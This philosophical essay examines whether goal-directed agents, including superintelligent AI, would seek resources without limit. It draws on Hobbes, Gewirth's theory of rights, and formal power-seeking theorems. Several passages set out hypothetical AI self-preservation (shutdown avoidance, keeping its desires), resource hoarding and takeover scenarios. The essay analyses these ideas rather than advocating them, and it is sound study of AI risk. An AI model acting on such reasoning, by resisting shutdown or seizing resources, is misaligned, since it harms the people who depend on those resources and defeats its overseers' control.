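An agent can prepare for ordinary breakdowns by keeping a reserve. Suppose it needs ten working servers next month, and each server has a 0.1 probability of failing, independently of the others. If it holds exactly ten, a single failure leaves it short, and the chance that all ten work is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent. With spares, it can lose some servers and still have ten that work.

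| Servers held | Chance that at least ten work | Chance of having too few |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | about 2 in 3 |
| 12 | 89% | about 1 in 9 |
| 14 | 99% | about 1 in 110 |
| 16 | 99.9% | about 1 in 2,000 |
| 20 | 99.9999% | about 1 in 1.4 million |

An agent with ten servers might enlarge its holdings by buying six more, only to keep the capacity it already has. It could leave the six switched off until something broke, and it would never do more work than ten servers can do. By the four-question test the six are still additive, because they improve the agent's chance of success.

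The table also shows that this reason supports only a small reserve, even though the agent can never be certain of having enough, just as Bostrom's machine can never be certain of its paperclip count. The agent should stop at sixteen servers if having enough is worth a thousand times the price of one server, and at twenty if it is worth a million times the price. Stage I may require even less, since an agent can accept some risk to its capacity without contradicting itself.

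These figures assume that the servers fail independently. If they are all in one building that has a 1 per cent chance of losing power, even a thousand servers can't raise the agent's chance of success above 99 per cent. With thirteen servers in each of two such buildings that lose power independently, its chance is 99.9 per cent. Beyond a certain point, moving some servers to a second building therefore raises the chance of success more than adding any number of new ones to the first.

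Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, distinguish control over resources that matter to people from robustness, which is being in a position to achieve one's goal even if things go wrong. Someone catching a bus to the airport has a more robust plan if she has money for a taxi in case the bus breaks down. Levinstein and Rushing expect any capable agent with a distant goal to seek robustness, but think it much less clear that it would seek to control resources. How an agent can make its plan robust depends on its goal and on what it can already do. A machine calculating pi might care less about owning chip factories than about preserving an economy that can build, repair and improve them.

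Levinstein and Rushing's other example is less reassuring. They suggest that the pi machine might spread hardy microbes through the galaxy to do its calculations, because such a system would survive more disasters than one vast computer. This avoids turning everything into computer chips, but it is not a modest reserve, since robustness can require a lot of resources when the goal is to calculate forever. They also allow that a machine might turn to more aggressive measures if it saw people, or another AI that people might build, as a serious threat to its survival.

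### A rival who reasons the same way

A rival may respond to what an agent buys, whereas buying spares doesn't make breakdowns more frequent. Suppose two programs each need ten servers, and whichever holds more can seize the other's. Each has sixteen, which is plenty for ordinary failures. To be safe from the other, the first buys a seventeenth. The second then needs eighteen, the first needs nineteen, and so on. Each program is safe only if it has more than the other, so they can't both be safe. An agent that wanted only to keep using ten servers could end up trying to acquire thousands.

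If both programs can predict this, buying one more looks less attractive, because it brings safety only until the other responds. The value of this temporary safety depends on how long the lead lasts and what the leader can do with it. If a day's lead is enough to disable the rival, each program has a strong reason to get ahead first.

The result also depends on the assumption that an agent must have more than its rival to be safe. Suppose an agent is safe when it has at least k times as many servers as its rival. If k is greater than 1, the two can't both be safe. If k is 1 or less, which is likely where defending is easier than attacking, both are safe with sixteen each. Hobbes writes that no fixed number of allies makes people secure, because the number they need depends on a "comparison with the enemy we fear". But he adds that they have enough when the enemy's advantage is not obvious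 enough to tempt him to attack. By that standard, two evenly matched neighbours might both be secure.

An agent that needs superiority over its rivals may still reach a point where it can stop acquiring resources. If there are only a thousand servers in the world, an agent with 501 has more than all its rivals combined. Hobbes thinks it reasonable for a man without other security to master as many people as he can until he sees "no other power great enough to endanger him". This is alarming for everyone else, but it is a reason to achieve dominance rather than to keep growing afterwards.

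Hobbes thought that many people would be "glad to be at ease within modest bounds", but that a few enjoy conquest and pursue it further than their safety requires. He argued that modest people would not survive for long if they only defended themselves, so they have to expand too.

The economists Baliga and Sjöström (2011) model this passage as a game in *The Hobbesian Trap*. Two leaders decide once, simultaneously, whether to arm. Each knows her own cost of arming but not the other's, and every cost from zero to some maximum is equally likely. Suppose a leader who arms against an unarmed rival gains 1, before subtracting her cost, and an unarmed leader facing an armed rival loses 5. A leader whose cost is less than 1 will arm out of greed, whatever the other does.

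If the maximum cost is 4, a quarter of leaders are greedy in this sense. A leader whose cost is slightly above 1 would prefer peace, but she arms because her rival might be greedy. Leaders with slightly higher costs then have to fear her as well as the greedy ones, so they arm too, and this continues until everyone arms. Greed can be very rare and still start this process. If the gain from surprising an unarmed rival were only 0.1, every leader would still arm, even though only one in forty would be greedy.

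High costs can stop the fear from spreading. If the maximum cost is 10 and the gain is still 1, half of all leaders would rather be caught unarmed than arm. Only about one leader in six then arms, compared with one in ten who would arm from greed alone. The game has only one round, so it explains why a peaceful agent might acquire a weapon but doesn't imply that the agent would keep acquiring more.

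The race in *Leviathan* may not even require greedy people. Schaefer and Sohn (2021) argue in *Unravelling into war* that would-be conquerors play a surprisingly small part in Hobbes's reasoning. In their model, people care about how their holdings compare with other people's, and nobody knows how much anyone else cares. Trust then breaks down and everyone becomes aggressive, even if there are no conquerors. But agency doesn't imply caring about this comparison. The carpenter needs a van that works, and a neighbour's better van doesn't make her less able to fit kitchens.

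An agent that has no such concern may still have to keep up with one that does. Suppose k is one half and the rival doubles its servers every year because more servers always further its goal. The modest agent can stay at half the rival's size, but it too must double every year. One agent with such a goal can therefore give its neighbours a reason to grow for as long as it keeps growing.

### Promises, law and mutual protection

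Hobbes thought it rational for people to seek peace wherever they can hope for it, rather than go on acquiring power, and to give up their claim to everything if others will do the same. Anyone who gave up that claim alone would become prey to others. Because "covenants, without the sword, are but words", people need a ruler strong enough to punish those who break their word.

Gewirth also relies on institutions, though he bases them on rights and thinks that citizens should govern themselves. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he justifies a minimal state, with laws against crimes such as murder, robbery and fraud, as a necessary means of protecting people's rights. Many of his nonsubtractive goods consist in not suffering the harms that such laws prevent. If a court will make the carpenter's customer pay the £3,000 he owes her, she doesn't need to keep another £3,000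 in case he refuses.

He extends the idea to bad luck in *The Community of Rights* (1996), where he proposes that workers own the firms that employ them and that these firms compete in a market. If a firm were in danger of failing, a general organisation of firms would help it become more efficient or move into another line of business. This protection would give a firm less reason to build up a large reserve.

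Sharing risks can also reduce the total that agents need to hold. Suppose ten companies each need ten working servers and each keeps sixteen. Together they own 160, and the chance that none runs short is about 99.5 per cent. If they agreed to lend one another servers whenever someone ran short, 125 would be enough to raise that chance to 99.98 per cent. They would need 25 spares between them instead of 60, because all ten companies are very unlikely to have many servers fail in the same month.

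The agreement is worth this much only if the companies lend when asked. Hobbes argues that breaking such promises is foolish, because nobody can survive alone and people won't keep an ally they catch cheating. His argument depends on his belief that people are roughly equal, in that even the weakest can kill the strongest by plotting or by joining with others. An agent much stronger than everyone else might not need allies or fear punishment, so Hobbes's argument would not give the others a reason to rely on its promises.

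Partners must also be able to tell whom to trust. Baliga and Sjöström show that talk can help even when lying carries no penalty, provided there is little to gain by attacking an unarmed rival. In their extended game, each leader first announces that she is a hawk or a dove. Peaceful leaders say "dove" sincerely, and the most aggressive say it to deceive. Those in between do best by saying "hawk", because they then know what the other will do. Two declared hawks leave each other alone, whereas a hawk and a dove both arm. A leader who says "dove" and hears "dove" is very probably facing someone peaceful, and can risk not arming. As the gain from a surprise attack shrinks towards zero, the chance of peace approaches certainty. Baliga and Sjöström also argue that a third party who wants conflict can use talk to make the fear worse.

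Machines might have a better way to show that they can be trusted. Bostrom suggests that an agent could adopt promise-keeping as a final goal and let others verify the change. He presents this as an exception to goal-content integrity, since an agent that others can't trust may miss out on profitable deals. If machines could open their minds to inspection, which people cannot do, they might be able to rely on one another's promises without a ruler to enforce them.

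Protection also has to last as long as the agent needs it. Hobbes says an alliance for one battle is not enough, because people want to be secure for their whole lives. A delivery program that will shut down in the morning can rely on a contract with its hosting company. A program that expected to run for ten thousand years could reasonably doubt that any court would last that long, and might keep a larger reserve of its own. Between these extremes, an agent can rely partly on law and partly on savings, as most people do.

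Distrust doesn't always lead to endless conquest, even where no common ruler exists. Hobbes says kings stand like gladiators, with weapons pointed at one another, and keep forts and guns on their frontiers and spies in neighbouring countries. But he adds that their subjects can work and prosper behind these defences, and so avoid the misery of a war between individuals.

### The threat that would have to keep growing

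Whether an agent must grow to keep its capacity depends on what threatens it. It needs a few spares to cover breakdowns, and it may need only a lock and a police force to stop a thief. The need to grow is unlimited only if the agent faces a threat that always catches up with its defences, that it can resist only by acquiring more, and that no agreement or law will restrain. A rival that never stops growing could be such a threat, as could an endless series of new rivals, each stronger than the last.

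Acting for purposes doesn't by itself expose an agent to a threat from rivals, and Bostrom's singleton has no significant rivals by definition. He notes that some reasons to develop technology, such as arms races, would not apply to it. He also says that the possible existence of other superintelligences elsewhere would complicate matters in ways that are not fully understood, so a singleton that couldn't rule them out might still prepare for them. Otherwise, the main dangers it faces are accidents and its own mistakes. These are more like servers failing than like a rival buying servers of its own. Hobbes's argument therefore gives the least support to unlimited acquisition by the singleton, the agent that Bostrom expects to acquire the most. If the singleton has reason to expand forever, that reason must come mainly from its goal and from how little it would give up by expanding.

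## From valuing resources to pursuing them

An agent can be right that a resource would help it and still have no good reason to pursue it. Gallow, for example, says that a billion dollars might help him achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become a billionaire, because he values the wealth less than the time it would take to get it, and he might fail anyway.

In his definition, Bostrom moves from the usefulness of certain things to their pursuit in a single sentence, which Gallow splits into two theses. The convergent instrumental value thesis is that resources, technology and so on would probably be useful to a superintelligent agent if it had them. The instrumental convergence thesis is that it would probably be rational for the agent to pursue them. Predictions about what the agent will do depend on the second thesis. Gallow thinks people blur the two when they say an agent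 "will be incentivised" to get something, which could mean either.

Suppose the AI system that wants a second data centre values it at 100. Its request has a 30 per cent chance of approval, preparing the request takes work worth 20, and a refusal would prompt its owners to cut its budget, a loss of 15. The expected gain from asking is 0.3 × 100 − 20 − 0.7 × 15, or −0.5. The system therefore has good reason not to ask for the data centre, even though it has good reason to value it. Even if the expected gain were 5, the system should do something else with its time if that were worth 6.

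Stage I of Gewirth's argument bears only on the 100. On its more generous reading, an agent must count greater ability in favour of an option, but the argument doesn't establish how likely the agent is to succeed, what the agent would lose by trying, or what else the agent could do.

If we define power as the ability to pursue one's ends effectively at no cost, then every agent has reason to want more of it, and the gap between valuing resources and pursuing them can seem to disappear. Gallow replies that free birthday candles are useful in the same sense, but nobody concludes that superintelligent machines will fill the world with candles.

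Sharadin finds a similar gap in claims about reasons. He argues that a reason to do something is always a reason to do it *rather than* something else. A man called Brett is more likely to get almost anything he might want if he cooks and eats people than if he cooks and eats poison. That is no cause to fear Brett, because he will rarely face that choice. Similarly, a man who is better off with ten thousand blankets than with none seldom has to choose between those two amounts.

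### Money and bank robbery

Thorstad distinguishes three claims, each stronger than the one before:

- **Goal Realization:** there are several things that would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- **Goal Pursuit:** there are several things that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue such things so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose power.

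Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Goal Realization is about what would serve a goal, whereas Goal Pursuit is about what an agent with several goals will do.

Most people pursue money to some degree, but far fewer would rob a bank for it. Very few try to rule the world. Thorstad thinks this is partly because most people would find world domination unappealing even if they expected to succeed.

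Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is also different from unbounded acquisition. A machine that needed all of the world's farmland and nothing else would starve everyone, even though its acquisition would have a limit. Unbounded acquisition, meanwhile, might harm nobody if the machine gathered its matter from distant, lifeless stars. Levinstein and Rushing make the related point that controlling all the iron on Earth would decide humanity's fate, while controlling one of Jupiter's moons would not.

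Many writers support the catastrophic claim by arguing that people will build machines with the wrong goals. Thorstad replies that slightly wrong goals are not enough for catastrophe. A machine that cared a little too much about people drinking green tea would have an undesirable goal, but it wouldn't overthrow anyone to promote it. To do that, a machine would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or care so much about something else that it outweighed this concern.

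The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a machine told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, which gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad put this case to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, which answered that it would not infect anyone because its aim would be to save lives without causing needless harm. This answer shows that the model can recognise the mistake, but it is much weaker evidence about what an agent would do during a long task if nobody had raised the moral question.

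Agents can also pursue more of a resource than they can use. Thorstad describes a simple agent that learned in training to open chests with keys. When researchers put it in an environment with plenty of keys, it pursued the keys as an end in themselves and ignored the chests. Thorstad expects such errors to become rarer as systems train on a wider range of situations. But because they can occur, someone who reasons only from what is useful to an agent could also underestimate what it will pursue.

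### An extra option without extra resources

Several researchers have tried to replace these informal arguments with theorems. Most of the theorems are about options rather than resources. The two are easy to confuse because money often buys options, but an agent can gain an option while its resources stay the same.

Suppose the supermarket's delivery program has to choose a route for one lorry, which leaves at six in the morning. The route over the bridge is worth 10 if the bridge is open and nothing if it is closed. The ring road is worth 6 either way. At midnight the bridge is equally likely to be open or closed, and the program will find out which at five.

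| Choice at midnight | Bridge open | Bridge closed | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the bridge route | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Fix the ring road | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Choose at five | 10 | 6 | 8 |

If the program must choose the route at midnight, its best expected result is 6. Letting it choose at five instead raises this to 8, with the same 64 processors, lorry and fuel.

An agent may even have to turn down resources to keep an option. Suppose the hosting company offers the program eight more processors for the night, worth 1 to the program, on condition that it fixes the route at midnight. With the ring road and the processors it would get 7, which is less than it expects from waiting, so it should refuse. But if the ring road were worth 10, the option of waiting would be worth nothing, because the program would take the ring road whatever it learned.

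### Taking resources from other regions

The earliest of the four formal results is about resources. Thorstad describes it in detail in an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2015) imagine a universe divided into a finite number of regions. At each of a finite number of steps, an agent decides how to divide its resources among the regions and what to do in each. It aims to maximise the sum of the values it assigns to the state of every region at every step.

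They call a plan for a region a "cheap lunch" if it always returns the resources invested there and sometimes yields more. They prove that an agent that doesn't care what happens in a region loses nothing by taking a cheap lunch there, as long as this fits with the rest of its plan. They also prove that if the agent could use the proceeds to do better elsewhere, every best plan draws resources from the region. This second result also holds for a region the agent does care about, if the gain elsewhere is greater than the most it could lose there.

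Their illustration is a universe made of bits. A bit marked 1 holds energy, a bit marked 0 is spent, and a bit marked X is disordered. The agent gets a unit of energy by turning a 1 into an X, and can use a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible but values them more in some regions than others. Suppose it values each 1 at home at 1 and each 1 in the region where humans live at 0.1. Home has five 1s and five 0s, and the human region has eight 1s. The agent burns five of the human bits and uses the energy to fill its home region, gaining 5 and losing 0.5. Then it stops, because it has no 0s left at home and values the other three human bits more unburned. If it had a thousand 0s at home, it would burn all eight human bits.

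These theorems are therefore about gaining resources, but they assume that the agent has a worthwhile use for the resources and do not show that agents in general have one.

Thorstad finds the results plausible but unsurprising, since people also use up things whose welfare they care little about, such as coffee beans. He also points out that the model doesn't require the agent to put a low weight on the human region. Designers who set that weight high would get an agent that moves resources towards people. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think such an agent would still be dangerous, because human preferences are complicated and the agent would push the world into an extreme state that people are unlikely to want. Thorstad answers that this may be true but doesn't follow from the theorems.

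### Keeping options open

The computer scientist Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) prove a result about options. Thorstad treats their model as the leading one because most later power-seeking theorems build on it. An agent moves among a finite number of states, and a reward function gives each state a number. The agent wants the largest total reward, with later rewards counting for less. Turner and colleagues measure the power of a state s by how well an agent could do from there, averaged over the reward functions it might have:

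Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the best total reward the agent can get starting from s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because power concerns the future. E is the average. The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1, and is close to 1 if the agent cares about the distant future almost as much as the present. The fraction at the front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

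Suppose an agent can shut down for good or enter a room with two states, where it can stay in whichever it prefers. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to shutdown and the two states in the room. In four of them the highest reward is in the room, so an agent that cares mainly about the long run will enter. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that if one choice offers a copy of everything another offers, and perhaps more, then at least as many ways of shuffling the rewards favour the first choice as favour the second. This holds for any discount rate, provided each choice leads to states that the agent can't reach by choosing differently. Shutdown usually leads to a single state that the agent can never leave, so most reward functions favour avoiding it.

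None of this is about resources. Extrapolating from their theorems, Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents with γ close to 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. This conjecture needs a separate argument because, as with the delivery program, having more processors can mean having fewer options.

### Drawing desires at random

Gallow asks what we could predict about Sia, an imagined superintelligent agent, if we knew nothing about its desires. For each way the world could turn out, he draws a random number representing how well that world would satisfy Sia. The average is the same for every world, and a number is as likely to fall a given distance above it as the same distance below. Knowing how much Sia likes one world doesn't help us predict how much it likes another.

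If Sia makes a single choice between two acts, such as opening a mine or leaving the ore in the ground, it is equally likely to prefer either one. Gallow finds three biases when Sia has more options or makes a sequence of choices.

One bias is towards acts that leave less to chance. The value of an act with many possible results is an average of many random numbers, and such averages are seldom extreme. The value of an act with one certain result is a single random number, which is more likely to be the highest available (and also the lowest). This argument also assumes that the numbers are normally distributed. In Gallow's illustration with three acts, Sia chooses the most predictable act about 38 per cent of the time and the least predictable about 29 per cent.

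Sia is also somewhat more likely to keep its desires than to change them. Suppose it can either keep them and then choose between two prizes, or adopt new desires that will make it take the first prize. If it keeps its desires, it gets the better of two worlds, whereas changing them leads to a third. If the values Sia gives the three worlds are all set in the same way, keeping its desires leads to the best of the three two times out of three.

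Similar reasoning favours choices that leave more options for later. If Sia sees five prizes one at a time and can take only one, the first is the best for it only one time in five, so it usually does better to wait.

An agent can have more choices without being safer or richer. Gallow imagines that Sia can either stay safely alive, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. An agent that is equally likely to adopt any complete plan will probably play at least once, because most of the plans begin that way. The effect is weaker for an agent that decides by predicting its own later choices. Getting rid of people might not give Sia more choices either, because other agents tend to force decisions on it.

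Gallow finds no general bias towards resources. Gathering them would sometimes leave less to chance or open up more choices, and sometimes do the opposite.

Gallow draws Sia's desires about each world independently, which is less neutral than it looks. Sia may love a world with a million known digits of pi and loathe one with a million and one. The goals people discuss are usually more orderly, and many are to have as much of something as possible. If training tends to produce such goals, independent draws will understate how often agents pursue resources. But that depends on how training works, and Gallow himself concludes that we need to investigate what desires AI systems are likely to have.

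### Ranking positions by power

Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* partly defends the claim that such agents will seek power. Tarsney models an agent that moves through a decision tree and maximises expected utility. Each position in the tree makes available a set of lotteries, which are probability distributions over the possible outcomes. He assumes only that the agent's utility function is random, that no outcome is favoured in advance, that no utility function is ruled out, and that the agent is not indifferent between all outcomes.

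In the simplest of Tarsney's four definitions, one position gives more power than another if it offers every lottery the other offers and at least one more. A random agent is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position, since it can lose nothing and may gain. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it, and will accept some small risk to reach it. His other two definitions allow the outcomes to be relabelled before the comparison, and they support weaker predictions.

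Of the results about options, this one comes closest to supporting a claim about resources. Money, energy or computing power would extend the set in every direction if it made the agent more likely to succeed at anything it tried. Tarsney calls this connection "a bit more tenuous" than the ones he draws to survival and information, because real resources rarely help with everything. The delivery program's extra processors, for example, came with a condition that removed an option.

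Tarsney and Gallow reach different conclusions partly because they describe outcomes differently. Gallow lets Sia care about how a result is reached, so calculating pi on stolen computers and calculating it on Sia's own computers lead to different worlds. Two acts then never lead to the same world, and one can't offer everything the other offers plus something more. Tarsney's simplest definition applies when different routes can lead to the same outcome. That suits an agent that cares only about the digits of pi, but it excludes Thorstad's reluctance to rob banks. Tarsney acknowledges that an agent might be averse to power-seeking itself, and then nobody could be certain that it would choose more power.

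He also proves that no ranking of all possible positions by power will always predict what a random agent is more likely to do. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out an outcome of its choice, leaving the other three equally likely. In the other, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that dislikes only one outcome is certain to avoid it in the first position and has a 5/6 chance of avoiding it in the second. An agent that likes only one outcome has a 1/3 chance of getting it in the first position and a 1/2 chance in the second. We therefore need to know something about what an agent wants before we can say which position it will probably choose.

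The prediction is stronger when an agent has a good chance of absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for an agent of this kind, whatever its goal, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney expects most such agents to be tempted by such power unless they can already expect something very good or seeking power has very serious drawbacks. He thinks the theory may predict little in a world with many powerful agents, where nobody can hope to get close to absolute power and trying is risky.

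Once an agent can bring about any outcome with certainty, more resources can't add to its power, so even an agent seeking absolute power would have a point at which to stop. The other models are also finite. Turner and colleagues use a finite number of states, Gallow a finite number of worlds, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares a finite number of regions and steps, so these models can't show directly that an agent would never have reason to stop. A defender could reply that the part of the universe a machine can reach is also finite, and that it would be bad enough if an agent stopped only after taking all of it.

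### Can counting goals predict behaviour?

Thorstad objects that Turner and colleagues do not prove what the argument about catastrophe needs. Their most direct conclusion is that agents tend to avoid shutdown. That would explain why people could not easily stop a machine that was trying to disempower them, but not why the machine would try to do so. Power in their sense, which is being well placed to achieve one's goals, is also harmless in itself, since an agent might want it in order to save the whales.

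A defender can accept this and still find the theorem useful. If people plan to correct a machine's mistakes by switching it off, a tendency to resist shutdown makes every other mistake more serious. But this defence only supports a claim about machines keeping an option, and it remains a conjecture that they would also gather resources.

One of Thorstad's objections is a thought experiment called Dreamland. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with a huge network of states in which an agent does nothing but count sheep. The agent can move freely around the network but can never leave. If the network is large enough, it contains a copy of everything available outside, so by Turner and colleagues' theorem, most reward functions favour going in. Either most agents would go to Dreamland, in which case designers have an easy way to make them safe, or a sophisticated agent would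 see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same. In the latter case, we can learn little about what the agent will do merely by counting states.

The best answer is probably to count all of Dreamland as one outcome, just like shutdown, if the agent doesn't care which sheep it is counting. The world outside still contains many outcomes that the agent might care about. A version of the theorem then holds, but it requires an assumption about which differences matter to the agent. The assumption is reasonable for many goals, though it means that the argument no longer works if we know nothing about what the agent wants.

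The strongest objection to shuffling rewards is that an agent acts on the values it has, so the behaviour of agents with shuffled values is relevant only if the agent could easily have had those values instead. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. There are many more ways to harm her than to help her, so most ways of shuffling his values would make him a criminal. It doesn't follow that he is lucky not to be one, because his values came from his upbringing and not from a shuffle.

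Defenders can reply that training is less reliable than a good upbringing, and that designers may not discover a machine's goals before they release it. In a later paper, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli speculate that different reward settings would give a system different internal goals, and that most settings would produce power-seeking. Thorstad points out that this goes well beyond their theorems. Designers also don't pick settings at random, so the effects of most settings are a poor guide to the effects of the ones they choose. To support their reply, defenders need evidence about the errors that actually occur in training.

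Thorstad also objects that these models make machines wise enough to overpower humanity yet too foolish to understand why they shouldn't. The orthogonality thesis gives defenders a better answer here, since an agent could understand a moral objection without caring about it. Thorstad accepts that someone could argue for this, but says the theorems assume it.

How much defenders need to prove depends on what they want to conclude. Thorstad disputes the claim that agents are *likely* to pursue power to a catastrophic degree. Tarsney remarks that a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about. He is right that people should take precautions against dangers that are not likely. However, none of the theorems gives the probability that a machine trained for a purpose would seek power, because each either treats the agent's goals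 as random or assumes them.

### Robust plans and unfamiliar kinds of power

Levinstein and Rushing suggest why theorems about many possible goals can mislead us about an agent that has only one. Besides resource control and robustness, they describe "goal agnostic" power, which an agent has when an observer who doesn't know its goal expects it to get whatever it wants. This kind of power is useful for forecasting, but the agent has no reason to share the observer's uncertainty. Regan's Zeke knows that he wants to worship Baal, so a position isn't better for him just because it would also suit worshippers of Marduk.

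They expect a capable agent to plan by working backwards. It asks what would have to be true for it to achieve its goal, then what would have to be true for that, and looks for places where the plan could fail. It seeks resources only if they appear in this chain and getting them doesn't require giving up too much.

The paper illustrates what people may have to give up to pursue resources with the example of a great mathematician who wants to spend her life proving theorems. She needs enough money for food and shelter, and she would cross the street for another $10 million. But she may be unwilling to spend years getting rich, because she would have to stop proving theorems. The presidency of the United States would give her far more control over resources than $10 million would. Yet almost everyone would accept the money if it were easy to get, while many people would go out of their way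 to avoid being president.

Whether an agent pursues resources also depends on her other abilities. Someone who wants a hundred thousand followers on Twitter could become famous, pay people to follow her, write cruel jokes, or conquer the world and make following her compulsory. Her best option depends on her skills and what she already has. Levinstein and Rushing therefore remain agnostic about whether an advanced AI would seek control of resources in a dangerous way, and put the chance at about 25 per cent.

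All of these examples involve kinds of power that people recognise. *Will power-seeking AGIs harm human society?* (2025) questions whether an artificial general intelligence would recognise the same ones. Arguments that such a machine would seek power often assume that its internal model of how the world works would resemble ours. Without that assumption, it is unclear whether the machine would pursue money, influence or any other familiar kind of power. This weakens the case for expecting it to hoard the resources that people value. But a machine with a different model of the world might discover kinds of power that nobody has thought of, and people monitoring its money and processors might not notice it acquiring them.

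## What other agents' rights allow an agent to acquire

Someone else often already owns or depends on a resource that an agent has good reason to pursue. Stage I, in which the agent works out that it ought to defend its own freedom and well-being, gives it no reason to care about this. If the carpenter could get a second van by stealing her neighbour's, the only reason Stage I would give her not to is the risk to herself, but Gewirth's full argument implies that she must not steal it.

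### From my needs to your duties

In Stage II, the agent moves from "I ought to defend these goods" to "other people ought not to take them". Gewirth argues that she would contradict herself if she refused to take this step:

1. Because she acts for purposes, the carpenter must accept "I must have freedom and well-being".
2. Suppose she denies that she has a right to them. She then denies that other people ought to leave them alone.
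3. So she must accept that other people may take them away.
4. So she must accept that she may be left without them, which contradicts the first line.

So far the right is only prudential, meaning that the carpenter claims it for her own sake and need not expect other people to respect it. He gives the example of slaves, who can claim a right to freedom against masters who recognise no such right. If he is correct, rights do not depend on people first agreeing to a set of rules.

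Martin Golding objected that someone with no moral beliefs could avoid the contradiction by never talking about rights. Such a person would neither affirm nor deny that other people ought to leave him alone. Gewirth replies that even this person must accept that he ought to take a step his life depends on. He must then accept that he ought to be free to take it, and so that other people ought not to stop him. Critics of Stage II doubt that an "ought" about his own conduct leads to an "ought" about everyone else's.

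In Stage III, the carpenter asks why she has this right. If she says it is because she is good at her trade, she implies that she would lose the right if she lost her skill. But according to Stage II, she would have to claim the right whether or not she had the skill. The only consistent answer is that she has it because she is an agent with purposes, and every other agent can give the same answer.

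An exceptionally able agent therefore can't claim a larger right. Arval Morris, another critic, thought that Gewirth's theory would favour an elite, because people differ in their abilities as agents. Gewirth answered that the right depends on having purposes one wants to fulfil, which is "an absolute quality, not varying in degree". He accepted that people who have lost all ability to act have fewer rights, but among those who can control their own behaviour, greater ability doesn't bring greater rights. A superintelligent machine that was an agent in his sense would have the same right to freedom and well-being as the carpenter.

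These rights still allow an agent to acquire many things. As *Williams’ False Dilemma* explains, they protect people only from interference against their will, so someone who buys the carpenter's van with her agreement does not wrong her. The rights also protect only what she needs as an agent, not every purpose she has, so a collector can outbid her for a painting she badly wants because losing it leaves her no less able to act.

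### Whose need comes first

When rights conflict, Gewirth ranks the goods at stake by how much agents need them in order to act, so one agent's basic goods normally take priority over another's additive goods. The number of people on each side does not affect the comparison. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that the rich must help pay for poor people's health care because the poor need it, not because the poor outnumber the rich.

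In Gewirth's most extreme example, terrorists threaten to attack a city with nuclear weapons unless a lawyer called Abrams tortures his mother to death. Gewirth says Abrams must refuse, because the terrorists would be responsible for the deaths that followed. Many people will find this hard to accept, but anyone who does accept it can't justify killing an innocent person by pointing to the large total benefit.

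An agent that violates other people's rights loses some protection for its own. Others may use only as much force as they need to stop it, and a court may punish it in proportion to what it did. The state may also limit people's freedom when necessary to maintain institutions that protect rights.

The principle requires agents to help others as well as to refrain from harming them. An agent must help someone who cannot secure freedom or well-being by their own efforts, if it can do so at "no comparable cost" to itself. The carpenter need not give a stranger the insulin she needs to live, but she may have to give up an evening's pay to take him to hospital.

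This duty can require a wealthy agent to give away much of its wealth. If it costs £5,000 to save a life, an agent with £10 million could save hundreds of people without giving up anything as important to it as their lives are to them. Gewirth assigns much of this duty to the state, which can tax everyone who is able to pay. He also expects people to provide for themselves first if they can.

### How much wealth the principle allows

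Gewirth does not treat wealth as wrong in itself. He describes philanthropists' giving as an exercise of their right to freedom, which includes "the free use of the resources they own". He presumes that they earned their money by their own free efforts or received it from others who transferred it freely. This defence would not apply to money they got by fraud.

*Reason and Morality* discusses duties regarding additive goods separately from duties regarding basic and nonsubtractive goods. The distinction matters because an agent can wrong someone without taking anything she already has. If a rival firm bought every place on the bookkeeping course just to keep the carpenter out, she would keep her existing abilities, but the firm would have blocked a way for her to gain more. Other agents' rights also limit an agent's right to its own additive goods. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy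 notes that the right to an income doesn't include a right to earn it by selling drugs to children.

Gewirth, in *The Community of Rights*, treats unemployment, homelessness and poverty as violations of basic rights that the state must overcome. He prefers education and jobs to permanent welfare payments, which he thinks damage people's independence and self-esteem. He also proposes that workers own their firms. Rich people could still lend money to a firm, but they would not own or control it, so that "workers hire capital". This would limit the power that wealth gives over other people without setting a maximum amount of wealth. He thinks voters should decide whether to adopt this proposal, because it depends on facts about motivation and productivity that his principle does not settle.

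The principle is less clear about things that nobody owns yet. *Resurrecting Rights*, a review in Reason, criticizes Gewirth for defending property rights without defining them precisely or explaining how someone comes to own something. *The Community of Rights* justifies private property both by its consequences and by the purposeful labour that produces things. These justifications could conflict if a machine mined an asteroid before anyone else could reach it. The machine's labour would support its claim to what it mined, but if it kept everything, other agents might lack something they needed. If no other agent would ever need the asteroid, the principle gives the machine no reason to leave it alone.

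### Taking a village's electricity

Suppose the supermarket's planning system, with its 64 processors, is an agent in Gewirth's sense. It can power another 64 only by taking the electricity that pumps drinking water to a village of 300 people, who have no other supply.

If the system accepts only Stage I, it can count the extra speed in favour of the plan and has to consider the villagers only if they might retaliate. The Principle of Generic Consistency forbids the plan, because the processors are additive goods for the system and the water is a basic good for the villagers. It would still forbid the plan if only three people lived there, or if the system could use the processors to speed up deliveries to a million customers.

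If the villagers used the electricity to heat a swimming pool, they would lose much less, but the system still could not take it without their consent, because it would be reducing what they can do in order to increase what it can do. If they agreed to sell the electricity, the system could buy it without violating their rights.

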